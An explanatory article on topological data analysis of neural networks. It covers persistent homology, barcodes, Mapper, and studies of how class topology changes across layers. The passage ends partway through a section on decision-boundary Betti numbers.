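# Topological data analysis of neural network activations and weights

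## How persistent homology measures the shape of data

Topological data analysis (TDA) is a family of methods for describing the shape of a data set, meaning how many separate pieces it has, whether it closes up into loops, and whether it encloses voids. In topology, the branch of mathematics behind TDA, stretching or bending a shape does not change it. A circle and an ellipse therefore count as the same shape, but the digits 0 and 8 do not, because stretching cannot turn one loop into two. Scientists have used TDA on medical, genomic and financial data and, since the late 2010s, on the insides of trained neural networks. In *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis*, Ballester, Casacuberta and Escalera (2023) sort the neural-network work into four groups: studies of a network's wiring, of its input and output spaces, of its internal activations and weights, and of its training.

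Much of this work tries to link the shape of a network's activations or weights to properties people care about, such as how well the network handles new data. An unresolved question for nearly all of it is whether a simpler measurement, such as an average distance or a variance, would have worked just as well. Judging that requires knowing how the topological numbers are calculated.

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the vector it receives by a table of learned numbers called the weight matrix, adds a learned offset, and applies a simple function to every entry. The resulting vector is the layer's activation for that input. A thousand images produce a thousand activations at one layer, which together are the layer's representation of those images. These activations form a point cloud, which is a finite set of vectors with distances between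 them.

### Complexes, holes and thresholds

A point cloud has no interesting topology by itself because it is only a set of separate points. Connecting the points produces a simplicial complex, a shape built from simplices, which are points, edges, triangles, tetrahedra and their higher-dimensional analogues. The only rule is that a complex containing a simplex must also contain all of its faces, so a triangle always comes with its three edges and three corners. An ordinary graph is a simplicial complex with nothing larger than an edge.

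Betti numbers count the holes in a shape in each dimension: β0 is the number of connected pieces, β1 the number of independent loops and β2 the number of enclosed voids. *Topology of Deep Neural Networks* (Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim, 2020) includes as examples the surface of a sphere, with Betti numbers (1, 0, 1), and the hollow surface of a doughnut, with (1, 2, 1). The doughnut has two loops because there are two independent ways to travel around it. If the doughnut is filled in, one of those loops can be shrunk to a point and the void disappears, which leaves (1, 1, 0).

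Computing Betti numbers is linear algebra with zeros and ones, in which 1 + 1 = 0. A boundary map $\partial_k$ sends each $k$-dimensional simplex to the sum of its faces: an edge goes to its two endpoints, a triangle to its three edges. A combination of edges with zero boundary is a cycle. Some cycles surround nothing, because they are themselves the boundary of a set of triangles, and the Betti number discounts these:

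$$\beta_k = \dim \ker \partial_k - \operatorname{rank} \partial_{k+1}$$

When only the edges of a triangle with corners a, b and c are present, the boundary of ab + bc + ca is a + b + b + c + c + a. Each corner appears twice, so the sum is zero modulo 2 and the edges form a cycle. Nothing fills the cycle, so β1 = 1. Adding the filled triangle, whose boundary is that cycle, reduces β1 to 0.

The usual way to build a complex from a point cloud is the Vietoris–Rips construction, which joins every two points at distance $t$ or less and fills in every set of points that are all mutually joined. The result depends heavily on the threshold $t$. If $t is very small, the points stay separate, and if it is very large, they all form a single simplex with no holes. Hausmann and Latschev proved that for a smooth closed shape and a close enough sample, some threshold gives a complex with the right topology.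 But Chazal, de Silva and Oudot (2012) point out in *Persistence stability for geometric complexes* that this threshold depends on the geometry of the unknown shape and may be impossible to determine in practice.

Persistent homology uses every threshold instead of choosing one. As the threshold $t$ grows from zero, the complexes form a filtration, a sequence in which each complex contains the one before. Every piece, loop or void appears at some threshold, its birth, and disappears at a later one, its death. A piece dies when it merges into another piece, and a loop dies when triangles fill it in. The barcode has one bar per feature, running from birth to death. A persistence diagram shows the same information as points in a plane, with birth on one axis and death on the other. H0 is the part of the barcode that records pieces, and H1 is the part that records loops.

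The same procedure works on any weighted graph, with edge weights in place of distances. For neural networks, researchers often reverse the order and add the heaviest edges first, because they treat a large weight as a strong connection.

### The corners of a square

The four corners of a square with side 1 are enough to illustrate the method. Of the six pairwise distances between them, four are sides of length 1 and two are diagonals of length √2 ≈ 1.414.

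| Threshold | What the complex contains | β0 | β1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ≤ t < 1 | 4 points | 4 | 0 |
| 1 ≤ t < √2 | 4 points, 4 edges | 1 | 1 |
| t ≥ √2 | 4 points, 6 edges, 4 triangles, 1 tetrahedron | 1 | 0 |

Below 1, no two points are close enough to join. At 1, all four sides of the square enter. Three of them connect the four points, so three pieces die, and the fourth closes a loop. No triangle can fill the loop yet, because any three corners of a square include a diagonal pair. At √2, both diagonals enter and every set of three corners becomes a filled triangle. In the formula, six edges and four points give three independent cycles, and the boundaries of the triangles account for all three, so no loop remains.

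So the H0 barcode has three bars from 0 to 1 and one bar that starts at 0 and never ends, since there is always at least one piece. The H1 barcode has a single bar from 1 to √2.

That loop bar is fairly short because four points are a sparse sample. On a circle of radius 1, the loop lasts from 1.41 to 2 with 4 evenly spaced points and from 0.52 to 1.73 with 12. The length of a bar depends on the sampling as well as on the shape, although long bars are commonly read as real features and short ones as noise.

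### Why H0 is a list of spanning-tree edges

A minimum spanning tree connects all the points of a cloud with the smallest possible total edge length. Kruskal's algorithm builds one by going through all pairs of points from closest to farthest and keeping an edge only if it links two groups that are not yet connected. For $n$ points, it keeps $n - 1$ edges.

The filtration does the same thing. At threshold 0 there are $n$ separate points, so $n$ bars begin at 0. As the threshold rises, edges enter in order of length. If an edge links two different pieces, they merge and one H0 bar ends at the length of that edge. If both ends are already in the same piece, the edge closes a cycle and the number of pieces does not change. *Chromatic Topological Data Analysis* (2024) sets out the general rule that when simplices enter one at a time, each either creates a feature of its own dimension or ends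 one of the dimension below. The edges that end H0 bars are therefore exactly the edges that Kruskal's algorithm keeps. The finite H0 bars have the lengths of the tree's edges, and the one remaining bar never ends.

*Topological Residual Asymmetry for Bivariate Causal Direction* (2026) states this as a formal theorem, and *Fibers of point cloud persistence* (2024) proves a result that it calls "widely known to be true". Ties between edge lengths do not affect the result. The square has four equally short spanning trees, one for each side left out, and all four have edge lengths 1, 1 and 1. *TopoSteer* (2026), a paper about choosing the layers at which to steer a language model, states the general rule that the tree may vary but its list of lengths does not. The fact is restated often, sometimes with mistakes. For example, the sketch in *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Robust Detection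 of AI-Generated Texts* (2023) describes Kruskal's algorithm but calls it Prim's.

Any result about the H0 barcode of a point cloud is therefore a result about clustering and spacing. *A Primer on Persistent Homology of Finite Metric Spaces* (2019) proves that H0 of the Vietoris–Rips filtration is equivalent to single-linkage clustering, a classical statistical method that repeatedly merges the two groups whose closest members are nearest. The barcode alone contains somewhat less information than the clustering, because it gives the distances at which groups merged but not which points were in them.

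H0 barcodes leave out much of the shape of a set of points and are sensitive to its scale. Four points in a row at unit spacing have the same H0 barcode as the corners of a unit square, though one arrangement is a line and the other a loop. If a network doubles all of its activations, every H0 bar doubles in length while the shape stays the same. When an experiment finds that H0 bars lengthen during training or shrink in deeper layers, the first explanation to rule out is that the points moved farther apart or closer together.

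For weighted graphs with the heaviest edges first, the same argument gives the maximum spanning tree.

### Distances between barcodes, and stability

The two common distances for comparing barcodes both start by pairing bars in one barcode with bars in the other, though bars can also stay unpaired. Each pair has a value equal to the larger of the shifts in birth and death between its bars. Each unpaired bar has a value equal to half its length, the shift needed to shrink it to its midpoint. The bottleneck distance is the largest of these values under the best pairing, meaning the one that makes the distance smallest. The $q$-Wasserstein distance raises each value to the power $q$, adds the results and takes the $q$-th root, again under the best pairing. The difference matters for large point clouds. If the best pairing shifts each of 1,000 bars by 0.01, the bottleneck distance is 0.01 and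 the 1-Wasserstein distance is 10.

According to the stability theorem, a small change in the data causes at most a small change in the barcode. Cohen-Steiner, Edelsbrunner and Harer proved the original version in 2007, for barcodes that come from functions. In *A Survey of Topological Machine Learning Methods*, Hensel, Moor and Rieck (2021) treat it as a main reason why persistent homology is usable on noisy data. For point clouds, Chazal and his co-authors proved that the bottleneck distance between two Vietoris–Rips barcodes is at most twice the Gromov–Hausdorff distance between the clouds. The Gromov–Hausdorff distance is half the largest disagreement between corresponding pairwise distances when the points of the two clouds are matched as well as possible. If no point moves by more than δ, then no pairwise distance changes by more than 2δ, so the bottleneck distance is at most 2δ.

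The bound is also tight, as Chazal and colleagues note, and the square is an example. Enlarging it by 10 percent lengthens the sides from 1 to 1.1 and the diagonals from 1.414 to 1.556, so the loop's bar shifts by 0.1 at birth and by 0.141 at death. The bottleneck distance between the H1 barcodes is 0.141, which equals the largest change in any pairwise distance.

The theorem covers jitter but offers much less protection against stray points. For example, a single point added at the centre of the unit square, 0.707 from each corner, prevents the loop from appearing. The centre is already joined to all four corners when the sides enter at threshold 1, so every side immediately forms a filled triangle with it. One outlier in five points is a lot, but a cloud of activations with a few points scattered across the middle of a ring can lose its long bar in the same way. Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim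 describe smoothing the data and discarding outliers as standard preprocessing, which is sensible but adds another step that depends on the analyst's judgement.

Barcodes vary in their number of bars, so researchers summarize them before using them in a regression or a classifier. Total persistence is the sum of the lengths of the finite bars, which for H0 equals the length of the minimum spanning tree. Persistent entropy is the Shannon entropy of the bar lengths after rescaling them to sum to 1, and it is high when the bars are about equally long. A Betti curve gives the number of bars present at each threshold. Persistence landscapes turn the barcode into functions, and persistence images turn it into pixel grids.

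### Mapper

The other recurring tool in this literature is Mapper, which Singh and colleagues introduced in 2007. It produces a graph for people to look at.

A cover of a space is a family of subsets, usually overlapping, that together include the whole space. Its nerve has a vertex for each subset, an edge wherever two subsets overlap, a triangle wherever three have a part in common, and so on for larger groups. If four arcs cover a circle and each overlaps its two neighbours, the nerve is a ring of four vertices and four edges, with one loop, just like the circle. Theorems guarantee that the nerve matches the space in this way when the subsets and all their overlaps can each be shrunk to a point. *Topological Data Analysis and Mechanistic Interpretability*, an online essay on using these methods to study language models, gives those guarantees as the motivation for Mapper.

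With real data nobody hands over a good cover, so Mapper constructs one:

1. Choose a filter function that assigns one number (or two) to every data point, such as a coordinate.
2. Cover the range of that function with overlapping intervals.
3. For each interval, take the points whose values fall inside it and cluster them.
4. Draw one node per cluster, and an edge between two clusters that share points.

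Suppose the data lie on an upright circle, the filter is height, and there are three overlapping intervals. The top and bottom intervals each contain one arc, while the middle interval contains two separate arcs, one on the left and one on the right. Clustering separates the two middle arcs, so the result is four nodes connected in a ring. Without clustering, there would be three nodes in a row and no loop.

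Mapper graphs are easy to read, but they can easily mislead because the result depends on the filter, number of intervals, overlap and clustering method the analyst chooses. A single interval covering all the data reduces the circle to one dot, while a great many narrow intervals break it into small disconnected pieces. According to Ballester and colleagues, Liu and colleagues found that Mapper produced too many tiny components to be informative when applied to the outputs of neural networks, so they devised a variant that merges the small ones. Others have drawn Mapper graphs of the filters in image networks and of the features inside language models.

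### What each study has to decide, and what it costs

The word "topology" in a paper's title settles very little until one knows how the authors set up the calculation.

Researchers must first define what each point represents. A single layer can produce at least two different point clouds, one with a point for every input and another with a point for every neuron. The rows of a weight matrix form a third. Combining all classes of input into one cloud can hide a loop within a single class.

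The analyst also has to choose how to measure the distance between points. Euclidean distance is the default. Cosine distance uses only the angle between two vectors and ignores their lengths, and the essay on mechanistic interpretability uses cosine similarity to compare features. Naitzat and his co-authors argue that when the points come from a curved surface, the most appropriate distance is the one along the surface, since a straight line can pass through empty space off the surface. They estimate this distance from paths through a graph that connects the data points.

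A study may use the full barcode or compute Betti numbers at one fixed threshold, which takes less computation but brings back the problem of choosing $t$. Naitzat and colleagues compute barcodes once, on the input data, and then fix the scale to track how the shape of each class changes from layer to layer. Papers also define the scale differently. Bauer (2019), in *Ripser*, joins points at distance $t$ or less, as in the square above. Naitzat and colleagues join points at distance 2ε or less, so in their units the square's loop lasts from 0.5 to 0.707. This difference alone may make scale values from two papers differ by a factor of two.

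The number of samples is the last of these decisions and perhaps the most neglected. A theorem of Niyogi, Smale and Weinberger guarantees the right homology if the sample is dense enough relative to how sharply the underlying surface bends, but nobody knows how sharply a real network's representation bends. Adding samples also shortens the H0 bars, even when the underlying shape stays the same. Four points spaced evenly along a segment of length 3 give three finite bars of length 1, and adding the midpoints gives six bars of length 0.5. The average H0 bar lengths of two point clouds are therefore comparable only if the clouds have the same number of points.

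Computation limits how many samples can be used in practice. Filling loops requires triangles and filling voids requires tetrahedra, and 1,000 points have 499,500 possible edges, about 166 million possible triangles and about 41 billion possible tetrahedra. According to *GPU-Accelerated Computation of Vietoris-Rips Persistence Barcodes* (2020), the calculation for dimension $p$ on $n$ points involves a matrix with up to $\binom{n}{p+1}$ columns and $\binom{n}{p+2}$ rows. H0 doesn't need such a matrix because it can be computed from a spanning tree, which requires only the distances between points. Ballester and his co-authors give a running time of order $n^2$ for H0, with memory that grows only linearly under single linkage. For H1 and above, they give a running time of up to roughly the 2.4th power of the number of simplices, and memory that grows with the square of that number.

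Those are worst cases, and good software does far better. Bauer's program Ripser, now a standard tool, computes H0 with Kruskal's algorithm. For higher dimensions, it recomputes parts of the matrix as needed instead of storing the whole thing. It also has a shortcut for features that are born and die at the same threshold, which make up a large share of the pairs in the calculation. On a desktop computer, Ripser took 0.66 seconds and 116 megabytes to process 192 points on a sphere up to dimension 2, compared with 596 seconds and 3.4 gigabytes for the older package Dionysus. Bauer reports a time of 2.4 seconds for 2,000 points when computing only loops. Ripser processed 50,000 points on a torus in about two minutes, but that run ignored all distances above 0.15 and still needed 8 gigabytes.

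Computing loops is practical for a few thousand points, but large representations can contain millions of activations. Researchers therefore have a strong incentive to subsample or to compute only H0, which describes only the spacing between points.

### Null models and simpler rivals

Even randomly scattered points can produce an H1 bar, because with enough points some will form a ring around a gap by chance. The length of these accidental bars depends on the number of points, the dimension and the spread, so no single length threshold can identify real structure in every dataset. A study therefore needs a null model, which is data that lacks the structure of interest but otherwise matches the original as closely as possible. Researchers compute barcodes for many such datasets and check whether the original barcode stands out.

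Different null models test for different kinds of structure. Shuffling each neuron's values separately across the inputs preserves each neuron's distribution but destroys the relations between neurons. Drawing random points from a Gaussian distribution with the same means and covariances is a stricter test because it also preserves the linear correlations, so a bar that passes it reflects something beyond them. For weights, one can shuffle the entries of the matrix or use the same network before training. An effect that is just as strong in an untrained network is very unlikely to come from learning.

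A null model tests whether a topological number could have arisen by chance, but a number that passes this test may still be redundant. Ballester and his co-authors end their survey by asking for more ablation studies, which remove the topological component to see whether results get worse. They had reason to ask, because Girrbach and colleagues had shown that simpler summaries capture most of the information in one influential topological score for weight matrices.

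The alternatives in such comparisons include simple statistics, such as the variance or the mean distance, and three standard methods for studying activations. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a point cloud varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that varies most, and so on. It takes little compute and is often informative, but its output depends only on variances and covariances. Points spread evenly around a circle of radius 1 have the same variance in every direction as points spread evenly over a filled disc of radius √2. PCA therefore gives the same components and variances for both, although only the circle has a long H1 bar. Plotting the first two components would still make the hole obvious. Persistent homology has a clearer advantage when the loop does not lie flat in two or three dimensions.

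A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression that researchers train to predict a chosen property from a network's activations, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. High accuracy shows that the activations contain this information in a simple, linear form. Researchers must choose the property and provide labels in advance, whereas persistent homology requires neither.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. It is trained to reconstruct the activation accurately while using few directions at a time, in the hope that each direction will stand for one recognisable concept. *Topological Data Analysis and Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that the method provides no usable geometry on the set of features. The dictionary is a list that doesn't show which features belong together or how they are arranged.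 Engels and colleagues found that some of these features are arranged in a pattern, with the days of the week lying around a circle.

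## How the shape of each class changes from layer to layer

A classifier often receives classes that are tangled together, but its last step can only divide them with a flat boundary, so the earlier layers have to rearrange the data. Naitzat and colleagues proposed that trained networks do this by simplifying the topology of each class, which can enter as many pieces with many holes and leave as a single piece with none. They tested this by measuring the Betti numbers of one class at every layer. Most later studies either reuse their procedure or dispute their conclusion.

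### Following one class through a network

Naitzat and colleagues built three synthetic data sets with known Betti numbers. Each has two classes that are close together but don't touch.

| Data set | Construction | Betti numbers, class a | Betti numbers, class b |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-I | Nine disks (a) sitting in the nine holes of a larger disk (b) | (9, 0) | (1, 9) |
| D-II | Nine pairs of interlocked solid rings, one ring from each class | (9, 9, 0) | (9, 9, 0) |
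| D-III | Nine nested units: a ball (b) inside a sphere (a) inside a larger sphere (b) | (9, 0, 9) | (18, 0, 9) |

They trained each network until it classified every training point correctly and misclassified about 0.01 percent of new points. Then they passed a smaller sample through it, between 2,600 and 11,250 points depending on the data set, and recorded the activations of one class at each layer.

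Layers stretch and shrink the data by very different amounts, so a fixed Euclidean threshold would mean something different at every layer. One solution is to link each activation to its $k$ nearest neighbours and define the distance between two activations as the smallest number of links on a path between them. Every link counts as 1 regardless of its length, so doubling all the activations in a layer doesn't change these distances.

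They chose $k$ so that the input data had the right number of pieces, which gave 14 for D-I and 35 for the other two. They then chose a scale at which the numbers of loops and voids were also right, which was 2.5 for all three. They used the same $k$ and scale in every later layer. In these experiments the complex joins activations at distance 2.5 or less, without doubling the scale. Since distances are whole numbers of links, joined activations are at most two links apart.

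With this distance and a threshold of 1 or more, the complex joins all direct neighbours and never joins points from disconnected parts of the graph. β0 is therefore the number of connected parts of the nearest-neighbour graph. An ordinary graph search can count these, so only the loops and voids require homology.

### What the Betti numbers did

The networks had four to ten layers, mostly 15 neurons wide, with variants from about 5 to 50. They used three activation functions, which a layer applies to each entry. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Leaky ReLU multiplies negative numbers by 0.2 and leaves positive ones unchanged. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is a smooth S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. Naitzat and colleagues list 41 combinations of data set, activation function and layer widths, with at least 30 successful networks for each and 1,286 in total.

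On the nine disks, β0 fell from layer to layer with a similar profile in repeated runs. It fell fastest with ReLU, more slowly with leaky ReLU and slowest with tanh, where it also varied more between runs and sometimes went up. The loops in the interlocked rings were the hardest features to remove, and some lasted through many layers of the tanh networks. In a smaller example, a ReLU network with three neurons per layer was trained to pick out five disks in a square, and β0 for the disks went 5, 4, 4, 4, 2, 1, 1 from layer 2 to layer 8.

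Layer width made some difference on the nine disks. Networks with six neurons per layer simplified the class sooner than networks with fifty, and a three-neuron bottleneck in the middle caused a large drop in topological complexity. On the other two data sets, widening the layers beyond 15 neurons had a negligible effect.

The first few layers did little in any network, so in shallower networks the whole reduction happened in the last layers. Naitzat and colleagues conclude from this that depth helps partly because complicated data need more layers to simplify. Shallow and narrow networks also failed to reach the required accuracy more often, and the curves include only the networks that reached it.

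### Real data, and how much the scale matters

The same authors repeated the experiment on handwritten digits, radio signals from possible pulsars, measurements of genuine and forged banknotes, and electrical readings from faulty motors. The networks all had ten layers of ten neurons and test accuracies of 95 to 98 percent. Nobody knows the true topology of such data, so they could not use it to choose a scale and instead computed barcodes at every layer.

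For the digits, they reduced each image to its first 50 principal components and trained the network to tell one digit from the other nine. The table gives β0 + β1 + β2 for images of the digit 0 at every second layer.

| Activation function | Scale | Input | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh | 1.5 | 525 | 356 | 233 | 156 | 30 | 9 |
| leaky ReLU | 1.5 | 525 | 182 | 38 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
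| ReLU | 1.5 | 525 | 106 | 13 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| tanh | 2.5 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 12 | 1 | 4 |
| leaky ReLU | 2.5 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU | 2.5 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At scale 3.5 the total is 1 throughout, except for a final value of 3 in the tanh network. The input class therefore has 525, 6 or 1 features, depending on the scale, and at the largest scale there is nothing to simplify. The steady decline that Naitzat and colleagues emphasise is clearest at the smallest scale. If they counted links here too, β0 can't depend on the scale, and the digit would be a single piece at every scale. The other 524 input features at the smallest scale would then be loops and voids, which may be noise because nearly all of them disappear by the next scale.

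The results for the other three data sets show the same trend as those for the synthetic data. In the banknote data, loops and voids vanished with both activation functions tested, but the class of genuine notes became one piece with ReLU and stayed in two pieces with tanh.

### Can a tanh layer change topology at all?

A homeomorphism, which is a continuous map with a continuous inverse, leaves every Betti number unchanged. The function tanh is a homeomorphism from the number line to the interval between −1 and 1. A tanh layer also multiplies by a weight matrix. If that matrix is injective, meaning it never sends two different vectors to the same place, the layer is a homeomorphism from the data to its image.

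Most of the tanh networks in the experiment should satisfy this condition until the end. Those for the nine disks, for example, widen from 2 dimensions to 15, stay at 15 and narrow to 2 only in the last layer. A matrix that doesn't reduce the number of dimensions is injective except in rare degenerate cases, so in exact arithmetic the nine disks would remain nine pieces until the last layer, but the measured β0 declines before then.

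Naitzat and colleagues were aware of the problem and attribute the decline to rounding. Computers store a limited number of digits, so tanh returns exactly 1 once its input is large enough, and distinct points can merge. By their formula, this happens for inputs above about 19 in double precision and above about 3.5 in the 16-bit format they discuss. They suspect that this is why low-precision arithmetic works so well in deep learning. Running the same trained network at higher precision would test the explanation, since the lost pieces should return if rounding is the cause.

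This account cannot explain why leaky ReLU simplified the data faster than tanh did. Leaky ReLU is strictly increasing and has a continuous inverse, so it is a homeomorphism, as tanh is. It also never levels off, so it has no flat region in which rounding could merge points. The difference between homeomorphisms and other maps may still explain why ReLU was faster than leaky ReLU.

Uneven squeezing could produce the same curves without any change in topology. Suppose the data are two segments of the number line, from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3, with points every 0.01. The 14 nearest neighbours of every point lie in its own segment, so the graph has two pieces. A layer that computes tanh(3x) shrinks the gap between the segments from 1 to 0.0049. For the last point of the first segment, the 14th-closest point in its own segment is now 0.0065 away, farther than the start of the second segment. Some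 of its 14 nearest neighbours are therefore in the second segment, which joins the two pieces of the graph and lowers β0 from 2 to 1. The topology of the data has not changed, because the map is a homeomorphism and the remaining gap is far too large for rounding to close.

Naitzat and colleagues describe their distance as robust to geometric changes. That holds when a layer rescales everything equally, but a layer that shrinks the gaps between pieces more than the pieces themselves can still make them appear merged. Denser sampling would help to distinguish this from a real merger, which would remain however many points were added. With ten times as many points in the example and $k$ still at 14, the neighbours are much closer, and the same layer leaves two pieces.

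ReLU can produce real mergers because it sends every negative number to zero. It can also fold the plane, since two ReLU neurons together can compute |x|. Applying |x| to both coordinates turns two concentric circles of radius 1 and 2 into two quarter-circles that a straight line can separate, which no homeomorphism of the plane can do. So the ReLU curves probably reflect both real topological change and squeezing, in proportions that can't be determined from the published Betti numbers.

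### Why the last layer says little

Accurate classification nearly guarantees that each class has a simple shape at the output. The final step of these networks, softmax, converts the last layer into one probability per class. These probabilities add up to 1, so with two classes every output lies on a line segment. No subset of a segment can have loops or voids, so β1 and β2 are zero at the output of any such network, trained or not.

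Hajij and Istvan (2021) prove in *Topological Deep Learning* that a softmax network separates the classes exactly when it maps each class into the region closest to that class's own corner of the output space. A class could still form several separate pieces inside that region, but Naitzat and colleagues trained their synthetic networks until the outputs were concentrated near 0 and 1, which pushes all of a class towards one corner.

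In 2020 Papyan, Han and Donoho described neural collapse, which happens when training continues after a network classifies all its training data correctly. In the last layer before the output, the activations of each class contract towards their mean, and the class means become equally far apart. If the contraction were complete, each class would be a single point, with one piece and no holes, whatever its original shape.

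Neural collapse can be detected without topology. It is usually measured by the ratio of the variation within classes to the variation between them. Comparing this ratio with the Betti numbers at each layer would be a good test of what topology adds, because the two can disagree. For example, if a class consists of nine separate disks that all shrink towards their common mean at the same rate, its variance falls, but its nearest-neighbour graph still has nine pieces.

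The earlier layers have much more freedom. A network can make classes separable without simplifying either of them. For example, it can lift the two concentric circles into three dimensions by giving each point a height of x² + y². The circles are then at heights 1 and 4, and a flat plane fits between them while both remain circles. The final projection can do all the simplifying. The layer at which the Betti numbers fall therefore depends on the solution that training found, and it is the informative result of these experiments.

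The weight matrix can also simplify the data's shape, as the activation function does. Hajij and Istvan followed a ring-shaped data set through a small ReLU network and found that a layer going from five dimensions to two flattened the data into a curve. The weight matrix contributed to this collapse by projecting away dimensions. This also applies to tanh networks wherever they become narrower.

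### A twisted torus

*Topological Data Analysis of Neural Network Layer Representations* (Shahidullah, 2022) used a more complicated shape, a torus in four dimensions with a twist like that of a Klein bottle, a closed surface with only one side. A network with hidden layers of 10, 30 and 10 neurons learned to distinguish points on the surface from random noise with about 98 percent accuracy. One version of the network used ReLU and another used tanh.

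In both networks, the first two layers had features resembling those of the original surface, though with much shorter bars. Plots of the principal components looked like a continuous deformation of the surface for two layers of the tanh network but only one layer of the ReLU network, which fits the idea that ReLU changes topology sooner. Shahidullah clustered the activations at each layer before computing barcodes, and the clusters became so noisy that he could not obtain a barcode for the third ReLU layer. He used only one network per activation function and calls none of the results conclusive.

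### Larger image networks

In *Experimental Observations of the Topology of Convolutional Neural Network Activations*, Purvine, Brown and colleagues (2022) studied ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. This convolutional network produces a vector at each position in the image. In one set of experiments, they picked a vector at random from each of 50,000 images, and in another they used the vectors from all positions. They drew Mapper graphs with vector length as the filter.

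In the last layer, the graph had a centre of mixed classes and branches that were each dominated by one class. The branches were less distinct in earlier layers. Node purity, defined as 1 divided by the number of classes in a node, rose with depth. The last layers of four networks trained on larger photographs gave similar branching graphs.

These graphs show classes moving apart, whereas Naitzat and colleagues measured the shape within a class. A class can separate from the others and still have holes. The purity score is also crude, since a node with 99 dogs and one cat scores the same as an even split. A linear probe at each layer would measure separation more directly. Purvine and colleagues computed barcodes, but they pooled all the classes and used the results to compare layers, so there are no Betti numbers per class to compare with the earlier curves.

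In his master's thesis, *Characterization of topological structures in different neural network architectures*, Świder (2024) analysed one class at a time. He studied VGG19, a plain convolutional network; the residual networks ResNet-18 and ResNet-50; and a vision transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of patches. The data were CIFAR-100 photographs, with 500 training images in each class.

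Świder found no general simplification. The number of H1 bars in VGG19 rose between the fourth and eighth convolutional layers and then levelled off. In both residual networks it increased with depth, most sharply in the final stage. In the transformer it rose to around 500 in the middle blocks and fell to about 300 in the eleventh. He concludes that the simplification Naitzat and colleagues reported does not occur in the residual networks or the transformer.

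The two studies measured different things, though. Świder counted every bar in the barcode, however short, while the earlier study counted the features present at one scale. Most of his loops and voids died soon after they appeared, as accidental ones do, so a class could gain H1 bars even while contracting into one compact blob. His H0 counts can't settle the matter either, because they equal the number of points left after outlier removal. The same problem affects the transformer, where this step discarded more than 50 of the 500 images for some classes in the eleventh block.

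The thesis does show that small networks on synthetic shapes are a poor guide to how barcodes behave in large networks. Świder also cites a 2021 study by Wheeler, Bouza and Bubenik in which topological complexity did not fall steadily with depth, even in simple feedforward networks, and better-trained networks tended to have more complex representations. Their measure also used the whole barcode.

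Świder's thesis compares barcodes from three versions of ResNet-50: one with random weights, one trained on other images, and one trained on those images and then on CIFAR-100. In the first stage of the network, the barcodes of the two trained versions looked alike and differed from those of the random one. By the last stage, all three were largely distinct. Training therefore changes the barcodes, although much of the difference might come from a change in the spread of the activations.

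### Networks that must reconstruct their input

If merging pieces loses information, networks that have to recover their input should merge them later. *Topological Simplification in Predictive Coding Networks* (Shaw, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on predictive coding networks, which are inspired by the brain. Each layer predicts the activity of the layer below it, and the network repeatedly adjusts its activities to reduce the prediction errors instead of computing its answer in one forward pass. The same process can also run in reverse to generate an input that matches a class fixed at the output.

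They reused the nine disks, 14 neighbours and scale of 2.5, and trained 30 copies of every network to at least 99.9 percent accuracy. The networks had eight hidden layers and between 130 and 240 hidden neurons in total. To summarise when simplification happens, they took the average depth of the drops in β0:

$$\mathrm{COM} = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell\,\Delta(\ell)}{\sum_\ell \Delta(\ell)}$$

Here Δ(ℓ) is the amount by which β0 at layer ℓ falls below its previous minimum. If β0 goes 9, 9, 6, 6, 3, 1 from the input to layer 5, the drops are 3 at layer 2, 3 at layer 4 and 2 at layer 5, so COM is (2·3 + 4·3 + 5·2)/8 = 3.5. Later increases do not count, so a brief dip has the same effect as a permanent merger.

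Predictive coding networks simplified the disks an average of 3.6 layers later than ordinary feedforward networks with the same layer widths, activation function and accuracy, and they were later for every architecture tested. This is a large gap on a scale from 1 to 9, and the matched design makes it one of the more convincing results in this area. However, the result is based on connected parts of a nearest-neighbour graph, so it could as easily reflect pieces staying well separated for longer as a difference in topology.

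Larger predictive coding networks also simplified the data in later layers. The Spearman rank correlation between COM and the total number of hidden neurons was 0.76 for ReLU, 0.79 for leaky ReLU and 0.72 for tanh. This is consistent with the earlier finding that narrow networks simplify the nine disks in earlier layers. In a linear fit, 100 extra neurons delayed simplification by 1.79 layers with ReLU and by a little over 0.9 layers with the other two activations.

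Shaw and colleagues measured reconstruction error by generating 1,000 inputs from each network and averaging their distances to the nearest real point of the same class. This error had a correlation of −0.58 with COM, so architectures that simplified later tended to reconstruct better. They interpret this to mean that merging pieces early makes reconstruction worse. Network size may confound the result, since larger networks simplify later and may reconstruct better for unrelated reasons. A correlation among networks of equal size would be more persuasive.

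Shaw and colleagues have less evidence from real images. On handwritten digits, the number of pieces again fell with depth, but they trained only a few architectures and focused on two thresholds, because lower ones left the data in fragments and higher ones quickly joined everything. The reconstructed digits were too poor or unstable to report, so the only evidence linking late simplification to good reconstruction comes from the nine disks.

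## Holes and pieces in decision boundaries, and adversarial examples

A classifier's last step separates classes with a flat boundary, but the corresponding boundary in input space can be curved and split into many pieces. With two classes, a network can compute one score per input and choose the positive class when the score is above zero. The decision region of the positive class is the set of inputs with a positive score, and the decision boundary is the set of inputs with a score of exactly zero. With more classes, each class's region is the set of inputs for which that class has the highest score. A region includes every possible input the network assigns to that class, even inputs that look nothing like real data.

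*On the Complexity of Neural Network Classifiers* (Bianchini and Scarselli, 2014) illustrates the Betti numbers of regions with letters drawn in the plane. A region shaped like "BI" has two pieces and two holes, while a "D" has one of each. The Betti numbers of a region usually differ from those of its boundary. If the positive region is a ring, it has Betti numbers (1, 1), for one piece and one hole, but its boundary is two circles, with Betti numbers (2, 2). The negative region is the disk inside the ring plus everything outside it, with Betti numbers (2, 1).

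### How many holes a network can make

Bianchini and Scarselli bounded the sum of the Betti numbers of the positive region. In the table, $n$ is the number of inputs, $h$ the number of hidden neurons and $l$ the number of hidden layers. Arctan is S-shaped, like tanh.

| Hidden layers | Activation function | Some network reaches at least | No network exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
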